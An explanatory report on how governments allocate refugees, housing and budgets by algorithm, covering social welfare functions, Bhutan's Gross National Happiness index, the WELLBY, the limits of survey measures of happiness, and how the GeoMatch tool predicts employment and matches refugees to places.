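# Algorithmic allocation of people and resources, and the limits of maximising welfare in government

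## Allocating people by algorithm: the basic ideas

An allocation algorithm is a procedure, run by computer, that assigns people to places, jobs or services, or recommends such assignments. Governments use these procedures when there are too few good places for everyone, such as towns with work for refugees or flats in decent streets for households on a waiting list. Officials have long decided who goes where by queues, quotas, lotteries and their own judgement. A computer can run any of those, but it can also search a very large number of possible assignments for the one that scores highest on some measure, which no official could do by hand. Some writers on public policy think the measure should be happiness, or welfare more broadly, but the systems in use aim at something narrower, most often employment.

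### Objective, constraint and capacity

The measure is called the objective, and the algorithm has to make it as large as possible. A constraint is a condition that every permitted assignment must meet, even if this lowers the objective. The most familiar constraint is capacity, the number of people each place can take.

An invented example shows how these interact. A city has room for one refugee and a town has room for two. Three refugees need places, and someone has estimated each one's chance of having a job a year later.

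| Person | Chance of a job in the city | Chance of a job in the town |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 |

All three would do better in the city. If A goes there, the expected number of jobs is 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.6. With B in the city it is 1.9, and with C it is 1.5. Maximising total employment therefore means sending B to the city, even though A has the best prospects there, because living in the town would reduce A's chance of a job only slightly but B's a great deal.

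Now suppose a nationality quota bars B from the city. The best permitted assignment puts A there, and the total drops by 0.3 of a job to 1.6. The quota is a constraint, so it would apply however large the drop. A government that only wanted to discourage B's placement there could instead subtract a penalty from the objective, which a large enough gain in jobs would outweigh. With a penalty of 0.2, B would still go to the city, because that assignment would score 1.7 and the alternative 1.6.

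Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, write the general problem as maximising W(U(d)) over every d in S. Here d lists what each person receives (in the example, a place), U converts that into how well off each person is, W combines the individual results into one number, and S is the set of assignments that the constraints permit. The notation separates decisions that a finished system tends to combine. A refugee who ends up in the wrong town may be there because of a bad estimate of her prospects (U), because her loss counted for little against other people's gains (W), or because a quota left no better place available (S).

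Capacity is often set by political decision rather than by a count of beds or vacancies. The Dutch "spreading law" gives each municipality a quota of asylum seekers to house. In July 2026 the asylum minister put ten municipalities under extra supervision for missing theirs, as Darroch reported in *Van den Brink steps up pressure on councils to house refugees* (2026). An algorithm working under such a law would take the quotas as given, and the debate over whether they are right would happen outside the algorithm.

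### Social welfare functions

Adding up individual results is only one way to combine them. Economists use the term "social welfare function" for any rule that ranks social outcomes by combining individual welfare levels. The table shows the usual ones for n people with welfare levels u₁ to uₙ, and the result of each for three possible divisions between two people.

| Function | Formula | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.4) |
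|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Average | (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) ÷ n | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Weighted sum favouring the worse off | r × lowest + r² × next lowest + … (here r = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| Product (Nash) | u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Minimum (maximin) | the lowest of u₁, …, uₙ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The first two allocations to compare are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), where the numbers are two people's chances of a job. Under (1, 0), one person is certain to work and the other is certain not to, while under (0.5, 0.5) each has an even chance. Both allocations have a sum of 1 and an average of 0.5, so these two functions rank them equally. The weighted sum, the product and the minimum are all higher for the equal split. In a real system, maximising total predicted employment gives no basis for choosing one division over the other.

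Total and average welfare always rank outcomes the same way as long as the group stays the same. The rankings can differ when people enter or leave. For example, a town's average may rise just because a badly-off resident has moved away.

The weights in the table depend on rank. The worst-off person counts most, and a smaller r increases that person's relative weight. Weights can also depend on who each person is. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) describe a "social planner", a real or imagined body that represents society's preferences and chooses how much each individual's welfare counts. If the planner counts the first person double, the unequal split (1, 0) scores 2 and beats the equal split, which scores 1.5. If the planner counts the second person double, the unequal split scores only 1 and loses to the equal split, which still scores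 1.5. Counting everyone equally is also a choice, as Rosenfeld and Xu point out, though it is rarely presented as one.

Functions that have agreed so far rank the divisions (1, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) differently. The sum and the product both rate (1, 0.4) higher. The minimum rates it lower, because the worst-off person has 0.4 instead of 0.5 and the minimum ignores the other person's gain of 0.5. The weighted sum rates (1, 0.4) higher at r = 0.5, but rates the equal split higher once r falls below 0.2. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, traces maximin to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, and the product to the mathematician John Nash's 1950 solution to how two parties should bargain.

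These functions differ in how much a better-off person may lose so that a worse-off person gains one unit. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) gives this rate for a family known as alpha-fairness. It is the ratio of the better-off person's welfare to the worse-off person's, raised to the power α. Suppose one person's welfare is 0.8 and the other's is 0.2, a ratio of 4. At α = 0, which corresponds to the plain sum, the rate is one for one. At α = 1, which corresponds to the product, a small gain to the worse-off person justifies a loss up to four times as large to the better-off one. At α = 2, the loss can be up to sixteen times as large, and as α grows without limit, the rule becomes maximin.

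Computer scientists often use a scale called the p-mean, which raises every welfare level to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. It gives the same rankings as alpha-fairness with p = 1 − α. *The Long Arm of Nashian Allocation in Online p-Mean Welfare Maximization* (2025) identifies p = 1 with the average, p = 0 with the Nash function and p = −∞ with the minimum. On this scale, (1, 0.4) still ranks above (0.5, 0.5) at p = −2 but below it at p = −3. Nash showed that his solution for two people follows from a set of axioms, which supports choosing p = 0, but only for people who accept those axioms.

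Some of the functions give odd results. The product is zero whenever one person's welfare is zero, so (1, 0) and (0.1, 0) tie. *The Long Arm of Nashian Allocation* avoids this by sharing part of every item equally among everyone, which works for food or money but not for places to live, since a family can't be divided among towns. Rosenfeld and Xu also list a function that takes the average and subtracts the variance multiplied by a penalty λ. With λ above 4, that function rates (1, 0.5) below (0.5, 0.5), although one person has gained and nobody has lost. Threshold rules require someone to decide how much inequity or loss of total welfare is unacceptable. *Operational Research* describes two versions. One follows maximin until the loss of total welfare becomes unacceptable, then switches some people to the sum. The other follows the sum until the inequity becomes unacceptable, then switches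 to maximin.

All these calculations depend on 0.5 meaning the same thing for both people. That is a fair assumption for the chance of a job, but much less obvious for happiness. Rosenfeld and Xu list the need to measure and compare welfare across individuals among the standing criticisms of the approach.

### Three kinds of system

Allocation systems differ in the information they use to make each assignment. Some apply fixed rules to area statistics, some match people based on their stated preferences, and some match them based on the outcomes a model predicts.

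The Rotterdam Act, a Dutch law of 2005, is a fixed rule based on area. According to the university VU Amsterdam, it targeted neighbourhoods with crime problems and an excessive concentration of disadvantaged households. *Exclusion as urban policy*, a review of the law's effects in Rotterdam, reports that the local government may refuse a residence permit in those neighbourhoods to anyone who has lived in the region for less than six years and has no income from work, a pension or a student loan. A clerk could apply this rule with a checklist, and it involves no search for the best assignment. Danish social housing law also ties consequences for tenants to statistics about their area.

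Matching on stated preferences starts with each person ranking the options. Chen and Hooker cite a real case in which researchers assigned projects to university students, treated the students' rankings as their welfare, and tried various social welfare functions on them. A ranking gives the order of a person's preferences but not their strength, so converting it into numbers requires a further assumption. People who understand the allocation rule may also misreport their preferences to get more of what they want.

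HIAS, an American resettlement agency, has used software called Annie MOORE to predict which communities offer refugees the best chance of finding work. Employment serves here as a proxy, a measurable substitute for refugees' welfare. Annie's developers claim, in a summary published by the OECD, that it raises the chance of employment by at least 30 per cent compared with manual placement.

*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) compares two ways to distribute a fixed aid budget so as to maximise total welfare. One selects recipients using a forecast for each individual, and the other gives aid to everyone in the worst-off areas. Targeting areas was more efficient when budgets were small, data expensive, average welfare low, inequality high and individual welfare hard to predict. This result is a theorem about a simplified model in which aid raises every recipient's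 welfare by the same amount, up to a ceiling. Placing people is different because a town may suit one family and not another, and an area average discards the information needed to match them. The condition about prediction still applies, however, because individual scores are of little use if a model cannot predict who would do well where.

### Deciding and recommending

An algorithm makes a decision if its output takes effect without anyone having to adopt it, and a recommendation if an official has to accept the output and can choose something else. Annie makes recommendations, while the software that Italy's education ministry used in the 2010s to assign teachers to posts made decisions, which teachers challenged in court.

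A system that is formally advisory can settle nearly every case in practice. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swiss placement officers kept final authority over where refugees went but followed 97 per cent of the recommendations they were shown. About half of those recommendations were drawn at random from the available slots, without using employment predictions, and the officers did not know which ones. The figure does not prove that the officers were careless, because every recommendation already satisfied the quotas and they may have had no good reason to object.

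### Who gets placed

The people subject to these systems are mostly refugees, public employees and tenants of social housing. They depend on the body that places them for something they cannot easily get elsewhere, which makes a placement hard to refuse. A teacher who turns down a distant post may have to give up the job. The Swiss authorities consider a refugee's preferences only in narrow legal exceptions, such as close family ties or health needs, and the law restricts later moves between the country's 26 regions, called cantons. Newcomers with a salary easily pass the screening under the Rotterdam Act. Those it shuts out are supposed to find a home in another neighbourhood, but professors who studied the law found that struggling people can hardly do so, according to NL Times, a Dutch news site.

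Institutions have more room to resist than the people being allocated. When a Dutch council misses its quota, the ministry first invites it to talks, and the state can designate a building without the council's consent only at the last of six stages. Asylum seekers have no comparable procedure for bargaining over the quota that determines where they live.

### The distance from a happiness maximiser

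No government is known to assign people to places by maximising a happiness index, though a small or unpublished scheme could exist. The employment tools use the most similar method. They predict each person's employment outcome in each place and search for the assignment with the best total. Public registers routinely record employment, whereas a happiness maximiser would need a forecast of how satisfied each person would be in each place. It would also need a government willing to act on that forecast.

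Bhutan comes nearest in its choice of measure. The government shares out money using its Gross National Happiness (GNH) index, a welfare index that gives a single number for how well the people of an area are doing. BBS's *NA rejects recommendation to use gewog's method to allocate budget* (2024), a report by the national broadcaster, describes a formula that divides annual grants of 34 billion ngultrum, the Bhutanese currency. For districts, the formula uses resident population, land area and the GNH index. For gewogs (groups of villages), it adds three more criteria, including poverty and access to transport. The formula allocates only money, and it weights the index alongside the other criteria rather than searching for the division that would raise happiness most.

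Even so, the formula has been contentious. A parliamentary committee wanted the same criteria for every tier of local government, but the finance minister replied that the GNH index already covers the remaining criteria for districts, and the committee lost the vote. It had also criticised a smoothing step, which the minister defended by saying that without it the largest grant would exceed the smallest by almost 600 per cent. The committee's chairman objected that smoothing leaves small places and needy ones with similar sums. A year later, leaders in the district of Chhukha made much the same complaint, saying that a gewog of 1,500 people was getting the same budget as one of 4,000 (Dem, 2025, *Calls for fair block grant allocation resurface in Dzongkhag Tshogdu*). If they are right, the GNH index makes very little difference to what a gewog receives.

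## How happiness and welfare are turned into a number

The GNH index in Bhutan's grant formula turns interviews of about 150 questions each into a single score for each district. Any welfare index goes through much the same steps. Someone writes the questions, sets a scale for the answers, sorts the questions into areas of life (called domains), decides how much each should count, and combines the results for everyone in a region. A different choice at any step can change which region scores higher.

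The shortest method uses a single survey question. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and people answer from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). A region's score is the average answer. The statistician sets no weights, because respondents decide for themselves how much their health, income or family should affect their answer. Cooper (2020) writes in *Quantitative Models of Well-Being to Inform Policy* that most researchers assume life satisfaction is the closest survey measure to what economists call utility.

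### Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index has 33 indicators in nine domains. For the latest edition, interviewers spoke to 11,052 people aged 15 and over, 96.6 per cent of the sample, between April and July 2022. The official report, *GNH 2022* (Ura, Alkire and colleagues, 2023), gives a threshold for each indicator. A person who reaches it is "sufficient" in that indicator, and a person who falls short gets nothing for it. The table lists eight of the 33 indicators.

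| Indicator | Domain | What counts as sufficient | Share of a person's total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | Psychological wellbeing | At least 19 on a scale from 5 to 25 | 3.7% |
| Self-reported health | Health | "Excellent" or "very good" | 1.1% |
| Sleep | Time use | At least eight hours | 5.6% |
| Work | Time use | No more than eight hours | 5.6% |
| Schooling | Education | Six years | 3.3% |
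| Artisan skills | Cultural diversity and resilience | Some skill in at least one of 13 crafts | 3.3% |
| Political participation | Good governance | Plans to vote, and went to a local meeting in the past year | 4.4% |
| Government performance | Good governance | Ratings of the government that add up to at least 28 out of 35 | 1.1% |

Each domain carries a ninth of the total weight. *Gross National Happiness*, a summary by the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, justifies this by arguing that all nine are equally important in themselves. It adds that, within a domain, subjective answers get far lower weights than objective facts. Weights also depend on the number of indicators in a domain. Time use has two and psychological wellbeing has four, so a full night's sleep adds one and a half times as much to the score as being satisfied with life. The thresholds also discard information,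 since someone who sleeps seven hours and someone who sleeps four both score zero for sleep.

A person's score is the sum of the weights of the indicators in which they are sufficient, and ranges from 0 to 100 per cent. The index classes anyone with 66 per cent or more as "happy" and everyone else as "not yet happy". These labels describe a person's circumstances more than their feelings. Someone who is sufficient throughout six domains scores 66.7 per cent and counts as happy, even if they fall short on every indicator of health, education and living standards. James Foster, an economist who wrote one of the report's forewords, defends a cutoff well below 100 per cent on the grounds that people flourish in different ways and some will not want, or be able, to meet every condition. This is a good reason not to require weaving or embroidery, but it is weaker when the unmet condition is good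 health.

The national figure comes from this formula:

GNH = H + (N × A)

In the formula H + (N × A), H is the share of people who are happy, N is the share who are not yet happy, and A is the average score of that second group. The Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies' *GNH Indicators for GNH Index & GNH of Business Assessment* calculates the 2022 index as 0.4808 + (0.5192 × 0.5789) = 0.781. The same calculation for each of the 20 districts gives scores from 0.708 in Tashi Yangtse to 0.869 in Bumthang.

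In effect, the formula takes an average in which every happy person counts as 1 and everyone else counts as their own score. A person who crosses the cutoff by going from 65 to 66 per cent raises their contribution by 0.35, from 0.65 to 1. Someone much worse off who goes from 45 to 60 per cent adds only 0.15, and someone who drops from 90 to 70 per cent makes no difference. An official who had to raise the index quickly would do best to focus on people just under the cutoff, although OPHI describes the index's purpose as helping everyone below it. The index rose from 0.743 in 2010 to 0.756 in 2015 and 0.781 in 2022. About four-fifths of the rise between 2015 and 2022 comes from a larger share of people above the cutoff, and the rest from higher scores among those below it.

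The cutoff also confuses people who read only the headline. Asia News Network (2023) announced that 93.6 per cent of Bhutanese "report feeling happy", but that figure covers everyone who scored at least 50 per cent. It includes the 45.5 per cent whom the report calls "narrowly happy" and counts as not yet happy. At the official cutoff, 48.1 per cent were happy. *Țara care folosește indicatorul de Fericire Națională Brută*, a Romanian news item from Știrile ProTV on the 2022 index, warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that everyone below the cutoff is unhappy. Only 6.4 per cent fall into the "unhappy" group.

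### The WELLBY

The UK Treasury uses a much simpler unit, the wellbeing-adjusted life year or WELLBY. One WELLBY is a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year. A programme that raises the life satisfaction of 100 people by half a point for two years produces 100 WELLBYs, and so does one that raises that of ten people by five points for two years. The unit makes it possible to compare a bus route with a counselling service, but only by treating a small gain for many people as equally good as a large gain for a few when the totals match.

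This is the plain sum again, applied to survey answers, so whether it favours poorer people depends on how policies affect their satisfaction. Cooper describes how the Treasury's manual for appraising spending draws on work by the economist Richard Layard and two colleagues, who estimated how fast an extra pound loses its value as income rises. They put the elasticity at 1.3, which makes a pound worth 2 to the power of 1.3, or about two and a half times as much, to someone with half the income. The manual therefore multiplies income gains for low-income groups by 2.5. Cooper points out that this multiplier gives poorer people priority only because it costs less to raise their satisfaction. Anyone who values equality for its own sake would have to add a further weight.

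Statisticians can build such a choice into an index without noticing. A standard regression on everyone's answers shows what raises total satisfaction, and an early analysis of the British data found that good health, not being unemployed and being in a relationship mattered most. Another British analysis focused on people with the poorest wellbeing, which is closer to maximin. It identified middle age, renting and lack of education as risk factors, as well as poor health, and found that combinations such as renting while unemployed and disabled were particularly harmful. Cooper suggests surveying the public on how much average wellbeing they would give up for a more equal spread if they did not know what position in society they would occupy.

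### Comparing one person's answer with another's

Two equally content people may rate their life satisfaction differently, one answering 7 and the other 9. The usual reply is that the answers correlate with facts researchers can check. Cooper lists income, employment, health, relationships and genetics as reliable correlates of life satisfaction, and reports that differences between nations and cultures distort the answers less than one might expect. In a large sample, the habits of people who answer high and people who answer low also tend to cancel out, as long as both kinds of people live everywhere.

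Comparing people's answers on a happiness scale works better for averages than for individuals. Suppose an algorithm has one good place left and two candidates. It predicts that the place would raise one person's answer from 3 to 8 and the other's from 5 to 7, so it chooses the first. But the first person may use the whole scale while the second stays near the middle, and averaging over other people won't correct the mistake.

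Even if everyone used the scale in the same way, it would only put the answers in order. "Very satisfied" is better than "satisfied", but the scale does not measure by how much. Suppose everyone in one town answers "satisfied", while in another 60 per cent answer "very satisfied" and 40 per cent "dissatisfied". If the four possible answers are scored from 1 for "very dissatisfied" to 4 for "very satisfied", the first town averages 3 and the second 3.2. If "very satisfied" counts as 3.5 instead, the second town averages 2.9 and the ranking reverses.

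The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang take the objection further. Each survey answer covers a range of feelings, and the data do not show how people are spread within that range. If happiness has no upper limit, a few people in the top category could be so much happier than everyone else that a town with worse answers overall has the higher true average. On their view, average happiness cannot be reliably compared without an assumption about how feelings are spread within each answer.

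The best reply is that some assumptions about the spacing of the scale are more plausible than others. Layard and his colleagues estimated that the 0 to 10 scale is close to linear, with the step from 9 to 10 worth slightly more than the step from 7 to 8. If they are right, many reversals in ranking can be ruled out, because they require the scale to be stretched much further. But they inferred this from the relationship between satisfaction and income, and Cooper thinks that asking people directly would be more reliable. An analyst can at least try several spacings and check whether the ranking changes. The ranking of the two invented towns changes after a small adjustment, but a town where nearly everyone is dissatisfied would still rank below both.

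Bhutan's index avoids part of the difficulty because it considers only whether a person reaches the threshold for each indicator. But its life satisfaction indicator adds up five ratings, for health, occupation, family, standard of living and work-life balance, and so treats a step in one as equal to a step in another.

### Adaptation and misreporting

People get used to both good and bad changes in their lives. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, whom Cooper quotes, give the examples of paraplegics who after a time of hardship report being only a little less happy than before, and lottery winners whose elation soon fades. Frey and Stutzer ask whether a court should award lower damages to a victim who adapts well than to one with the same injury who doesn't, and whether materialists who hate paying tax should be exempt from it.

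An algorithm that maximised reported satisfaction would keep sending some refugees to poor districts if they expected little and made the best of it, because their satisfaction would fall less there than other people's. Cooper warns of this kind of systematic neglect of groups with low expectations and a high capacity to adapt. Even if people who have adapted really do feel better, and the survey measures their feelings correctly, the complaint about fairness remains because the district is just as poor as before.

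Cooper discusses a measure called equivalent income that may avoid the problem. Respondents imagine being a reference person, perhaps someone healthy and single who works a normal week, and say what income would leave them as satisfied as they are now. A chronically ill respondent who has adapted to their illness would still name a low figure, because they would give up a lot of money to be healthy. However, if the reference person belongs to the ethnic majority, respondents from minorities have to put a price on being a different ethnicity. Leaving the reference person's ethnicity unstated avoids this, but the measure then misses the harm that discrimination does.

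Answers also become less trustworthy when decisions depend on them. People who think a low score will bring help have a reason to report one, and no office can check satisfaction as it can check income. This might happen with Bhutan's grants, though in 2023 OPHI described the use of the index in the grant formula as still at an early stage. If low scores brought a district more money, residents would have a reason to complain in the interview, while a local official judged by the index would want them to sound cheerful. Years of schooling are harder to invent than feelings of calm or generosity, which is one advantage of giving objective indicators more weight.

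Refugees may not answer questionnaires candidly, particularly when their answers help decide where they will live. *Location matching on shaky grounds* (Strasser Ceballos and Kern, 2025), a review of the software that countries use to place refugees, says that insecurity, lack of trust and uncertainty about how officials will use the information can affect refugees' answers. It adds that some may answer strategically when they know which towns are on offer. One partial remedy is to collect satisfaction data anonymously and use it only to learn about places, so that no one's own answers affect their placement.

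### The case for asking people

Despite these problems, some economists, including Layard and Paul Frijters, want subjective wellbeing to guide policy. They argue that gross domestic product, the usual measure of national success, leaves out environmental and social damage, rises when traders bid up assets without producing anything, and in rich countries may grow without making people's lives better. Life satisfaction, in their view, is much closer to what most people hope growth will bring. Cooper, whose review is mostly about the problems, says that the opportunity is hard to overstate.

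Measuring welfare by a list of good conditions brings back the question of how to weight them. One popular approach is to define the capabilities people need in order to pursue happiness, such as life and liberty, and try to provide them all. Cooper objects that someone can have every item on the list and still have a bad life. Advocates of the approach have also been unwilling to say how much each capability is worth. Bhutan's researchers did set weights, which meant deciding for the whole country how much sleep matters compared with life satisfaction. Asking people a single question about their life as a whole lets each of them decide the weights, including a monk who cares little about income and a parent who would take any job to be near her children.

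Subjective measures can also pick up harms that administrative records miss. A refugee with a steady job counts as a success in an employment database even if she knows nobody in her town, but in a survey she may say she is unhappy. A government that refuses to measure wellbeing will still base its decisions on whatever it already counts.

The case for using survey measures of wellbeing is strongest when evaluating policies across large groups, where individual habits of answering matter less and no respondent has much to gain by exaggerating. Using an optimiser to maximise the measure is harder to justify. Cooper knew of nobody who had run an automatic model to arrange people or places for maximum wellbeing, but described a thought experiment about why it could go wrong. Green space raises wellbeing, and so does wealth, which may depend on people living close together in cities. A model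 searching for the best balance might evaluate the option of abolishing cities. Its forecast for a country without cities would be worthless, because it would have been trained on data in which cities existed and their taxes paid for hospitals.

### Happy places and chosen places

In an article for VoxEU, the economists Edward Glaeser, Joshua Gottlieb and Oren Ziv raise a different objection. They accept that surveys measure happiness well but argue that people also want other things. Economists define utility by what people choose. If happiness were the same as utility, people would move to happier places until someone deciding where to live would be no happier choosing a different place.

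American data do not fit this. The three economists used a large health survey that asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, and adjusted the answers for age, education, sex, race and family composition. The adjustments changed little, and the adjusted and raw averages had a correlation of 0.94. Satisfaction was lower in New York, much of California and the declining industrial cities of the Midwest, and significantly lower in the areas whose populations had grown least since 1950. Yet people kept moving to the unhappy places, and movers favoured happier areas only slightly. Of those who moved between metropolitan areas in 2010–11, 8 per cent went to the 31 least happy ones, which held 10 per cent of the population.

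The economists used a second survey to check whether newcomers to declining areas were happier than existing residents, and found that the newcomers reported low satisfaction too. They seem to have gained financially in return. People in big productive cities were unhappy even in the cities' best days, but they earned higher incomes. After industry declined, house prices fell so far that wages went further than they would have elsewhere. The economists conclude that happiness is one of several things people want, and that a policy could raise reported happiness while leaving people worse off by their own judgment.

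Moving somewhere does not prove that a person wanted everything that came with it. Some movers may have misjudged how they would feel, and others may have had no affordable alternative. Experiments by Benjamin and colleagues, which the VoxEU article cites, help assess the first possibility. The researchers asked people what they would choose and how happy they expected each option to make them. The two answers usually agreed, but medical students, for instance, would knowingly give up some happiness for a place at a more prestigious hospital.

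British figures are a reason to be cautious about attributing people's wellbeing to where they live. Newspapers reported that people in the Outer Hebrides, a remote group of Scottish islands, had the highest wellbeing in the country. A later analysis found that much of the difference between places came from who lived there, a composition effect. Cooper does not think this settles the matter, because people who move to remote islands may be contented by nature or only because they moved. An algorithm that sent a stranger to the Hebrides because of the islands' high average would need to distinguish between these explanations.

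People who choose where to live can decide for themselves how much happiness to give up for income. An algorithm that maximised happiness would make that decision for everyone it placed, and might keep an ambitious engineer out of a gloomy city where she would earn twice as much. The systems now in use favour jobs over happiness, because they count employment but not satisfaction.

### What happens when a proxy replaces welfare

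Transport planners once tried to minimise road congestion. They took decades to see that freer roads encouraged more driving, which often brought the congestion back, and Britain eventually stopped using congestion as a measure of success. Employment is a more sensible proxy for how refugees are doing, but it too covers only part of what planners care about. Strasser Ceballos and Kern cite a definition of integration with six dimensions: psychological, economic, political, social, linguistic and navigational (the ability to find one's way around a new society).

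One study tested how much the choice of outcome to maximise matters by simulating GeoMatch, a placement tool that Switzerland has piloted, on survey data from 5,889 asylum seekers in Germany. It trained the model on those who arrived between 2013 and 2015, then used the algorithm to place the arrivals of 2016 to 2018 among the 16 German states, without sending any state more cases than it had actually received. One run maximised the chance of finding work within three years, and the other maximised social activity, a measure that combines membership of organisations, contact with other people and participation in various activities. People counted as socially active if they scored above the median for their survey year.

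| What the algorithm maximised | Employment | Social activity |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (actual, roughly random placement) | 15% | 28% |
| Employment | 31% (up 98%) | about 32% (up 14%) |
| Social activity | about 19% (up 28%) | about 44% (up 56%) |

These gains are simulated. Nobody moved, and the improved rates are a model's predictions, which can make an algorithm look better than it is. Strasser Ceballos and Kern report that the model predicted outcomes poorly on the German data, and say their results do not show that algorithmic placement would beat the existing system overall. The social measure also compares people with the median, so at most half of them can count as active in any year. If better placements made everyone more sociable, the median would rise too.

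In the simulation, maximising either employment or social activity improved both, so neither had to be sacrificed for the other. But maximising employment achieved only a quarter of the available improvement in social activity. Changing the objective also sent about 88 per cent of people to a different state. Two independent random assignments across 16 equally large states would differ for about 94 per cent of people, so the two sets of placements had very little in common. Some of those people may have had nearly equal prospects in both states, but for others the choice of proxy could have mattered a great deal.

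Employment is also a rough measure of economic success. The American versions of these tools record whether a refugee has work 90 days after arrival, which favours a quick job over a good one. This yes-or-no record leaves out the type of work, the length of the contract and the working conditions. Whether a refugee has work also depends partly on employers' prejudices. Strasser Ceballos and Kern cite a Dutch study which found that Muslim refugee women who wear veils were at a disadvantage in the labour market. If employers in one town discriminate more than those elsewhere, a model trained on past records will learn that these women are less likely to find work there and will favour sending them to other places. That may help the women, but it would not address the employers' discrimination.

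Strasser Ceballos and Kern suggest that agencies consider an index covering several dimensions of integration, which again raises the problem of how to weight them. If the two rates in their simulation count equally, the employment run and the social run each score about 63 points. An algorithm designed to maximise the combined score might find a third set of placements that scores higher than either. But someone would still have to decide how many jobs to give up for one more person with an active social life.

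## How an algorithm predicts outcomes and matches people to places

Whichever measure a government chooses, someone has to predict it for places where the person has never lived. *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) proposed combining predictions of refugees' employment with a search for the best assignment. The group's tool is called GeoMatch, and in September 2026 its developers published what they believe is the first randomised trial of algorithmic refugee matching.

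### From past records to predictions

The Swiss State Secretariat for Migration (SEM), which runs the country's asylum system, keeps a register of asylum seekers' basic details and the periods when employers reported employing them. Bansak and colleagues used these records to train a separate model for each of the 26 cantons. Each model uses a newcomer's details to predict what share of their first three years they would spend in work in that canton. Every adult therefore has 26 predictions.

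Each model combines many small decision trees. A tree sorts past refugees with simple questions, such as whether they were under 30 on arrival or spoke Turkish, and its prediction for a newcomer reflects how past refugees with the same answers fared. The software adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. This lets the models capture how traits and places combine. For example, being young might matter a lot in one canton and hardly at all in another.

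The SEM chose which details the models could use: gender, age at arrival, marital status, the number of people in the case, year and month of arrival, nationality, and native language. Its register doesn't record education, occupation, work history or knowledge of the local language, so the models make the same predictions for a surgeon and a farm worker whose other details match.

A case is a person or household that the SEM places as a unit. At the SEM's request, GeoMatch scores a case by averaging its adults' predictions. A couple with predictions of 0.6 and 0 scores 0.3, the same as a couple with 0.3 each, although the first couple may be more likely to have at least one steady wage. The optimiser adds up scores by case, so each partner in a couple counts half as much as a single person.

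### Choosing the assignment

Let p(i,j) be the score of case i in place j, and let x(i,j) be 1 if case i goes to place j and 0 if it doesn't. The optimiser looks for the x values that make this sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i,j) × x(i,j)

Each case must go to exactly one place, so the x values for a case add up to 1. No place may receive more cases than its capacity c(j), so the x values for a place add up to at most c(j). The Swiss version also sets separate limits for several nationality groups in each canton.

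Take three invented refugees and three places with one slot each.

| Person | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Ben | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Carl | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

There are six ways to fill the slots.

| North | Centre | South | Total | Lowest individual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Carl | 1.45 | 0.30 |
| Ana | Carl | Ben | 1.60 | 0.20 |
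| Ben | Ana | Carl | **1.80** | 0.35 |
| Carl | Ana | Ben | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| Ben | Carl | Ana | 1.70 | **0.40** |
| Carl | Ben | Ana | 1.25 | 0.30 |

The assignment with the highest total, 1.80, puts Carl in South, which is the worst place for each of the three people. Swapping him with Ana would raise his chance by 0.25 but lower hers by 0.35.

Maximin makes that swap because it raises the lowest score from 0.35 to 0.40, even though the total falls to 1.70. Ana goes to South and loses nearly half her chance of a job. She is now the worst-off person, with a chance 0.05 higher than Carl would have had. Ben goes to North under both rules.

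Ten people can be assigned to ten slots in over 3.6 million ways, and twenty people to twenty slots in more than two quintillion. The optimiser doesn't have to list them all. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* (Lee, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is a standard matching problem, which a computer can solve by linear programming, a method for finding the best value of a sum under constraints.

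When every slot is full, the optimiser can raise the total only if some places suit some people better than others. Suppose a new factory raised everyone's chance of a job in South by 0.2. Every assignment sends one person to South, so all six totals would rise by 0.2 and their ranking would stay the same. A training course that raised Ana's chances by 0.1 everywhere would also leave the ranking unchanged. If strong candidates had the same advantage in every town and good towns helped everyone equally, a lottery would produce as many jobs as the best algorithm.

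### When cases arrive one at a time

An agency can choose among the six assignments in the table only if it knows about all three people before it places anyone. Swiss officers, however, have to place each case before they know who will arrive next. If Ana comes first and goes to her best place, North, then Ben's best remaining option is Centre and Carl is left with South. The total is 1.45 instead of the possible 1.80, because Ana took a slot that was worth only 0.05 more to her than Centre but 0.40 more to Ben.

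GeoMatch deals with this by simulating the cases it expects later. Its "minimum-discord" rule recommends the permitted canton where a placement is least likely to take a slot that those future cases will need. If the simulated arrivals often included people like Ben, who do well in North and badly elsewhere, the rule would tend to send Ana to Centre. Her placement would then depend both on a forecast of her own prospects and on a forecast of later arrivals, who might never come.

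### The 2018 backtest

The developers first tested GeoMatch with a backtest, an estimate from past records of what an algorithm would have achieved if it had been used. For Switzerland, they used register data from 1999 to 2013 and hypothetically reassigned people who arrived in 2013. The models predicted that employment in the third year would have been 26 per cent instead of the actual 15 per cent, a rise of 73 per cent.

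They ran a similar test on records of more than 30,000 refugees whom an American agency had placed between 2011 and 2016. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Impact Brief*, the median refugee would have been more than twice as likely to find a job within 90 days under the algorithm's placements. Jens Hainmueller, one of the developers, called algorithmic assignment "a rare policy reform that could deliver improved outcomes at almost no cost".

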